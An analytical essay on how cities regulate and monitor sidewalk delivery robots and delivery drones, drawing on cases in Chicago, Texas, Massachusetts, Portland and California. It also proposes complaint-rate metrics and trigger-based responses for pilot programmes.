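Chicago's city council approved a pilot programme for sidewalk robots in 2022. City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* describes a "small-scale" test under permits that last two years and can't be renewed. Robots may use sidewalks only in zones named in the permit rules. The transportation department was to assess whether the robots could work "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", but the announcement gave no figure for how much inconvenience would be too much.

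In Chicago, the delivery-robot company Coco received its licence in November 2024, and its competitor Serve began operating in September 2025. Objections grew as the companies added robots. Daniel La Spata, the alderman for the 1st Ward, temporarily barred Serve from the ward, held a public meeting with both companies, and then circulated an online survey about letting them expand. Futurism reports that the survey drew roughly 500 responses, of which nearly 83% "strongly disagreed" with expansion. La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco keep operating in the part of the ward it already served.

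Respondents chose whether to take part, and a Chicago ward has around 55,000 residents. If strong opponents were five times as likely to reply as everyone else, a ward split evenly between the two groups would produce a result of 83% strongly opposed. The survey therefore can't show that most residents were against the robots. Still, several hundred responses expressed strong opposition. That is a reasonable basis for postponing an expansion, since an alderman can reverse that decision later, but a weaker basis for a permanent ban. La Spata would have learned much more from a questionnaire mailed to 1,000 random addresses.

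Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, started a petition to pause the whole pilot. He had liked the idea of the robots until one came towards his family on a walk and they instinctively got out of its way. According to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, he wanted the city to publish its findings on safety and disability access, discuss them at a public hearing, and set clear rules. The petition had about 800 names at the time of that report and more than 4,600 by October 2026.

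The petition form also had an optional space for describing incidents, so it served as an unofficial complaints system. Reports came from 30 zip codes, mostly on the North Side. The most common complaint was obstruction, such as a robot stopped in the middle of a pavement or crossing, and some reports involved people with wheelchairs, walkers or crutches. The reports can't show how often robots block the way, because the number of uneventful trips is unknown. But they do reveal a problem that the usual metrics could miss, because a stopped robot can block people without hitting them.

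In March 2026, two delivery robots smashed glass bus shelters in Chicago. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that a Serve robot drove straight into a side panel in West Town on a Sunday, and a Coco robot hit a shelter in Old Town the following Tuesday. Both companies cleared the debris quickly and were liable for the repairs. Serve said it was reviewing the crash to make improvements. Coco called its crash "rare" and "isolated", and said it was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries.

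Coco's million miles cover every city where it operates. In Chicago, the two companies together had logged nearly 30,000 miles in 2025. If they had reached 50,000 by the time of the crashes, the local rate would be one broken shelter per 25,000 miles, or 40 times Coco's figure. Neither rate is reliable, because one is based on a single crash and the other on two. But a city deciding about its own pavements should ask for local mileage, since its shelters, kerbs and winters may differ from those in Los Angeles.

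The incident reports have problems too. The companies must report injuries to the city, and they reported only a handful of safety incidents for 2025. Some involved damage to robots, including one recovered from a canal and three that were flipped over. One man said he had tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. An inspector who has only the operator's record of an injury may never learn that the injured person gives a different account.

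A fault can also lie in the fleet rather than in any one robot. On 31 August 2026, a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that several robots had rerouted at once as they left their station. Even if each robot had kept its distance from pedestrians, the pavement would still have been impassable. Preventing this requires a limit on how many robots may be on one block at a time, and testing a single robot would not reveal the need for one.

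The service kept growing despite this. In December 2026 Serve expanded to the 6th Ward on the South Side, bringing its coverage to more than 670 restaurants in 15 wards, and it planned to enter five more neighbourhoods the following year, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. Asked about the March crash, a Serve director said the company had taken "the appropriate steps" with the city but didn't say what they were. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. Plaintiffs in two class-action lawsuits accuse Coco and Serve of collecting facial and hand data in breach of the Illinois biometric law, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Both companies deny it.

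### Few complaints in Santa Monica

Santa Monica, beside Los Angeles, has had a much calmer experience. Coco, the only operator there, runs 50 to 100 robots. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's programme, says that the city occasionally hears from someone whom a robot has treated "brusquely", but that such complaints are "pretty infrequent".

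The robots may well behave better there, the pavements may suit them better, or residents may have become used to them. But Thomas gave no number of complaints or trips, so nobody can calculate a complaint rate to compare with Chicago's. Chicago also had a campaigner handing out flyers that led people to a form with a space for incidents. A city without such a campaign would receive fewer reports even if its robots behaved the same way. To find out which explanation is right, both cities would need to offer the same complaint form, publicise it equally and publish the number of trips.

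Neighbouring West Hollywood has changed its terms after learning from its pilot. The 2020 pilot agreement contained no penalties, but the new contract includes annual fees, and fines for robots that break disability-access rules or leave their permitted area. Serve and Coco also pay the city $4 per robot per day from advertising, which goes into a fund for accessibility improvements. The whole scheme could raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year. This gives pedestrians something in return for sharing the pavement. It also gives the city a small financial reason to want more robots, so the officials who spend the money shouldn't judge the complaints.

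### Amazon's departure from College Station

Amazon began flying parcels in College Station, Texas, in late 2022. In 2024 it asked the FAA for permission to use a new drone, the MK30, and to fly far more often. FLYING's *Texans Push Back on Amazon's Proposed Drone Delivery Expansion* sets out the request:

| | Existing limit | Amazon's request |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per day | 200 | about 470 |
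| Days per year | 260 | 365 |
| Flights per year | 52,000 | more than 170,000 |
| Area served | 43.7 square miles | 174 square miles |
| Hours | daylight only | 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. |

Mayor John Nichols wrote to the FAA that July, welcoming the quieter drone but asking the agency to delay the extra flights, days and hours until Amazon had done more about noise. Residents near the base noticed the noise most during take-off and landing.

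Amazon expected the MK30 to be 40% quieter, but whether that offsets the extra flights depends on what the percentage measures. Flying 3.3 times as often adds about 5 decibels to the yearly average noise level. If the drone gave off 40% less sound energy, each flight would be only about 2 decibels quieter, so the average would still rise. If it sounded 40% less loud, each flight would be about 7 decibels quieter, and the average would fall. A council should therefore ask for the figure in decibels.

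The FAA received about 150 negative comments, far more than similar projects had, and in September 2024 it found no increased environmental risk. By then Amazon had met homeowners, agreed to fly less and said it would look for another base. Amazon instead let its lease run out and made its last delivery there in August 2025, according to FLYING's *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City*. Complaints probably contributed to Amazon's leaving, though Nichols said the company had chosen to move on to the next phase of its programme.

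An Amazon spokesperson said the company had received no complaints since the MK30 started flying. Either the new drone or the reduction in flights that Amazon had also promised could explain this, and the company's count might not include complaints made to the city. Later events in Richardson, where Amazon flies the same model, make it hard to credit the drone alone.

### Richardson and the one percent

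Richardson approved Amazon's base in 2025, and flights began that December. By June 2026 residents were protesting outside the warehouse with signs that read "Too low, too loud, too many". One resident, Nikki Anderson, had asked the city to restrict the hours or days of flying. A city spokesperson told Khaleej Times that Richardson had added no timing restrictions since the council's approval. The city did set up a web page where people could send complaints to Amazon and the FAA, according to CBS News, but this doesn't by itself give the council a count of them.

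Amazon replied that fewer than 1% of inquiries concern noise. Even if this is accurate, we can learn almost nothing from it about the people under the route. Suppose the company receives 20,000 inquiries in a year, most about late or damaged parcels, and 180 (0.9%) are about noise. If each of those 180 came from a different household among the 300 worst-affected, which live under the busiest routes, 60% of those households would have complained.

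Complaints' share of inquiries would also fall as the business grew. If Amazon doubled its inquiries by adding customers in other cities, the same 180 complaints would make up 0.45%, even if Richardson residents heard just as many drones. To measure disturbance, Amazon would have to divide the number of households that complained by the number it flies over, and show the result separately for those that hear the most flights. It should count households rather than complaints because one household can complain repeatedly.

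Some residents collected their own data. Stephanie Puri, a video game industry researcher, set up a tracker and counted 52 drones overhead on what she called a slow day, three of them at 150 to 170 feet. Amazon had promised only an average of 225 feet, and only for outbound flights, so three low passes don't break the promise. A minimum height for every flight, with an exception for the final descent, would give residents a limit they could check.

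Another resident, Kristi Graham, complained about drones flying over the back garden where her family swims and barbecues. She says Amazon did move the route to the front of her house.

A company could record this as a resolved complaint. The change may have given her family some privacy by the pool, but a drone over the front garden is about as loud indoors and is closer to the neighbours across the street. If the operator moves the route each time someone objects, flights will gradually become concentrated over households that don't complain, much as they would with opt-outs. The operator should therefore review the whole route after even a single complaint, including who will hear the drones after a change.

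### Who controls the air, the land and the pavement

Richardson's residents had trouble getting a remedy partly because no single body controls a drone delivery service. In the United States, the FAA governs the airspace, including whether an operator may fly and how high. Cities and towns regulate land use, so they can decide whether a warehouse may become a launch site and set conditions such as opening hours. They have far more influence before they approve a site than afterwards. As a neighbourhood representative told the council in Portland, Oregon, "The cost of voting today is practically nothing", whereas an approval would be hard to undo.

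Zoning also lets only the town that would host a drone base refuse it. Amazon's 7.5-mile delivery radius covers about 177 square miles, so the next town may get just as many flights but has no permit application to rule on.

States also have some power. In Massachusetts, Amazon needs approval from the state transport department's aeronautics division, according to Boston 25 News' *MassDOT responds as concerns grow over Amazon drone deliveries in Westborough* (2026). AVweb's *Amazon Pauses Connecticut Drone Delivery Plan* reports that 15 states and Harris County in Texas have sued the FAA, arguing that it didn't properly assess the environmental and safety effects before clearing the way for drone deliveries nationwide.

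Pavement robots are regulated more locally. Chicago's code forbids delivery robots without a city permit, so the council can end the service by taking no action. Authority is less clear elsewhere because some states have legalised the robots and limit the rules cities may add. When robots appeared in Glendale, California, councillors weren't sure who had the authority to regulate them, MyJoyOnline reports.

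Federal rules for drones may also change soon. An operator currently needs special permission to fly a drone where its pilot can't see it, and must repeat that slow process for each new location. A proposed rule called Part 108 would replace this with a standard procedure. It was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, just before its deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Residents would probably have fewer chances to object before flights begin, because there would be fewer separate federal decisions about individual towns. Local conditions on launch sites would then matter more.

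### Refusal in Westboro and Portland

Amazon wanted to launch drones from its existing warehouse in Westboro, Massachusetts, by the end of 2026. State legislators complained that the company hadn't settled its operating hours, flight paths, service range or number of daily flights. They called it unfair to ask a community to judge a proposal with so much undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon drone delivery plans spark 'serious concerns'*. Amazon replied that it was engaging with residents and would keep working through the town's process. The legislators had a point, since a service with 50 flights a day would be very different from one with 1,000, and surveys and public meetings can't show whether people accept a service that nobody has described.

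That October a special town meeting voted 510 to 13 for a bylaw on the noise, nuisance and privacy effects of commercial drone deliveries, with fines for violations, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts town approves new bylaw to restrict Amazon drone deliveries*. Those 523 voters were as self-selected as the people who answered La Spata's survey, but a town meeting is a legislature, so its vote is a decision as well as evidence of opinion.

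The bylaw still needs approval from the state, which has 90 days to decide, and it may not survive a court challenge. In 2017 a federal judge struck down parts of a drone ordinance in Newton, also in Massachusetts, including a ban on flying below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. Rules about what happens on the ground, such as where drones may take off, are more likely to survive a challenge than rules about flying.

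On 30 October Amazon asked to withdraw its application "without prejudice", which leaves it free to apply again. *After backlash, Amazon withdraws plans for drone deliveries* (Gehr, 2026) notes that the flights would have reached 15 neighbouring municipalities, whose officials had had little chance to take part. Amazon plans to return with a revised project, according to CBS News' *Amazon withdraws controversial drone delivery plan in Central Massachusetts town for now*. The withdrawal gives both sides time, but they still have to settle what flights the town would accept.

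Portland acted before deliveries began. *What's Amazon's next move on drone deliveries?* (Kirchmeier, 2026) reports that Amazon hoped to start there in 2027 and that the FAA had approved up to 1,000 flights a day from one warehouse. On 14 October 2026, all 11 councillors present voted to consider a moratorium on building drone facilities. One sponsor said a moratorium would only pause development while the city wrote rules, according to OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026).

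The vote didn't impose a moratorium, and the council couldn't adopt one before the end of November because Oregon's land-use agency must have 45 days' notice (Quinn, 2026, *City council votes on drone moratorium request*). The day before the vote, Amazon cancelled its first meeting with the permit office without giving a reason.

Objectors in Portland cited the experience of people in Texas, and residents of Richardson have been writing to officials in other cities where Amazon plans to fly. An operator that treats complaints in one suburb as a minor local problem may therefore face the same complaints from people who have never heard one of its drones at its next planning hearing.

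### What the operators offer in return

The companies have a real case, and the loudest opponents are not always the people who would use the service. Amazon offers delivery of tens of thousands of items in as little as 30 minutes, for a fee of up to $4.99, and describes its customers' response as "overwhelmingly positive". Even Graham's daughter once ordered ham by Walmart drone. On Chicago's South Side, the owner of a restaurant that tested Serve's robots objected to the idea that his area doesn't need what downtown has. It would be unfair for a city to keep robots only where residents are least organised, or to reserve a useful service for wealthy districts.

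Operators also argue that their machines reduce traffic and pollution. Amazon's electric drones produce no exhaust, and Chicago's transport officials hoped that sidewalk robots would replace car trips. The size of the benefit depends on what customers would have done otherwise. For example, if 50 of 100 robot deliveries replace a car journey, 30 replace a walk and 20 are orders that nobody would have placed without the robot, the robots prevent only 50 car journeys.

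Serve describes its robots as suited to trips of up to a mile and a half that aren't worth a human driver's time. If drivers turn those trips down, many of the trips may never have been car journeys. When a drone delivers a small box, a van may still have to bring heavier parcels to the same street, in which case the drone saves little driving. Operators could largely settle how much driving their services replace by asking a sample of customers how they would have got the item otherwise, and publishing the answers.

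The safety argument is stronger, at least for ground robots. Coco and Serve limit their robots to about 5 miles per hour, so a collision with one is far less dangerous than a collision with a car. Each car trip a robot replaces should make the road a little safer. But the remaining risk moves to the pavement, where people didn't have to watch for vehicles before. A fair comparison would count injuries per 1,000 deliveries for both robots and cars, including the cuts and falls that never reach police statistics.

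Some benefits go directly to pedestrians. Coco's routing data showed that three missing kerb ramps had cut off blocks of a busy Los Angeles street for wheelchair users as well as the company's robots, and the city added the ramps. Next City found that this was an exception, and cities don't yet appear to use such data much. A promise of better pavements should therefore count as a benefit only once someone has agreed to pay for the repairs.

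### A monitoring procedure

These cases suggest how a city could monitor a service after launch. The proposal below draws on their successes and failures, but it is not established practice and its numbers are invented.

A city needs to measure complaints both per trip and per household, because the two rates can rank districts differently. Suppose one district has 10 complaints, 1,000 trips and 5,000 households along the routes, while another has 30 complaints, 10,000 trips and 500 households. The first district has more complaints per 1,000 trips (10, compared with 3), but the second has more per 1,000 households (60, compared with 2). An engineer comparing the behaviour of two fleets should use the rate per trip, while a council that wants to know where the robots disturb residents most should use the rate per household.

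Bystanders need a way to complain that doesn't require an account, an order number or the name of the company. A pedestrian can copy the number from a robot, but someone in a garden with a drone overhead can give only a place and time, which the operator should have to match to its logs. The city should run the system, by telephone as well as online, and pass each report to the operator with a deadline for replying. It should count complaints and complainants separately, and ask people who report an injury to describe what happened in their own words. Regular surveys of households on the busiest routes would help show whether a drop in complaints means that people accept the machines or have given up complaining.

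The operator should report its trips or flights by street and by hour. Many cities already require robot companies to share location data in a standard format, but in Richardson residents bought antennas to find out what was flying over them. For drones, the report should include height and the number of passes near each group of homes. When an operator moves a route, it should publish the counts from before and after the change for every affected street, so that the household across the road from someone like Graham can see how the change affected it. The operator should publish only totals, because a list of individual trips would reveal who ordered what.

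Numbers lead to changes only if somebody has decided beforehand what will trigger one. Without that, the operator can call every incident isolated, and the council can react to whichever video has spread furthest. For a service with about 2,000 robot trips a month in a district and a limit of 60 drone passes a day over any home, the agreement might look like this:

| Event | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
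| A robot injures a bystander | Once | Robots stay off that street until the city has examined the log |
| A robot blocks a wheelchair user | Twice on one block in a month | The block becomes a closed area on the robots' map |
| People complain of obstruction | 8 separate people in a month | The fleet shrinks by half until the operator finds the cause |
| Drones pass over one home too often | More than 60 passes on any day | The operator reduces flights or spreads them, and publishes the new counts |

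The obstruction trigger has to allow for chance. If the normal rate is 2 complainants per 1,000 trips, a district with 2,000 trips a month should expect 4 complainants a month. Random variation alone will raise that count to 8 or more in about one month in 20. If the true rate doubles, the count will reach 8 in a little over half of months, so the city would usually notice within two or three months. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but penalize the operator more often for chance increases. Injuries and blocked wheelchairs are serious enough that the city should act without waiting for a statistical pattern.

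Each response should change a setting that an engineer can find, such as a minimum distance, a closed street, a flying height or the size of the fleet. It should also be possible to relax the limits. An operator that stays well below every trigger for six months could earn longer operating hours, which would give it a reason to behave considerately beyond avoiding penalties.

Finally, a pilot needs an end date and a rule for what happens then. Chicago's rule is good because the service stops unless the council votes to continue it, so the pilot can't become permanent without a decision. Its weakness is that the service can keep growing in the meantime. The five neighbourhoods due to get robots in 2027 will have had them for less than five months when the pilot expires in May, which is too short for the novelty to wear off, and by then hundreds of restaurants will have a reason to want the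 robots to stay. A city could stop the fleet from growing during the last six months and publish its findings well before the vote.

Glendale has set tighter terms for a one-year pilot with two operators, limited to 30 robots each. The city can cancel either agreement on 30 days' notice even if the operator has done nothing wrong, according to Butcher in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. The total cap of 60 robots keeps mistakes small and makes withdrawal practical. The short notice could discourage operators from investing in better sensors or local staff, so a city that wants such investment might promise a full year to any operator that stays within the agreed limits.
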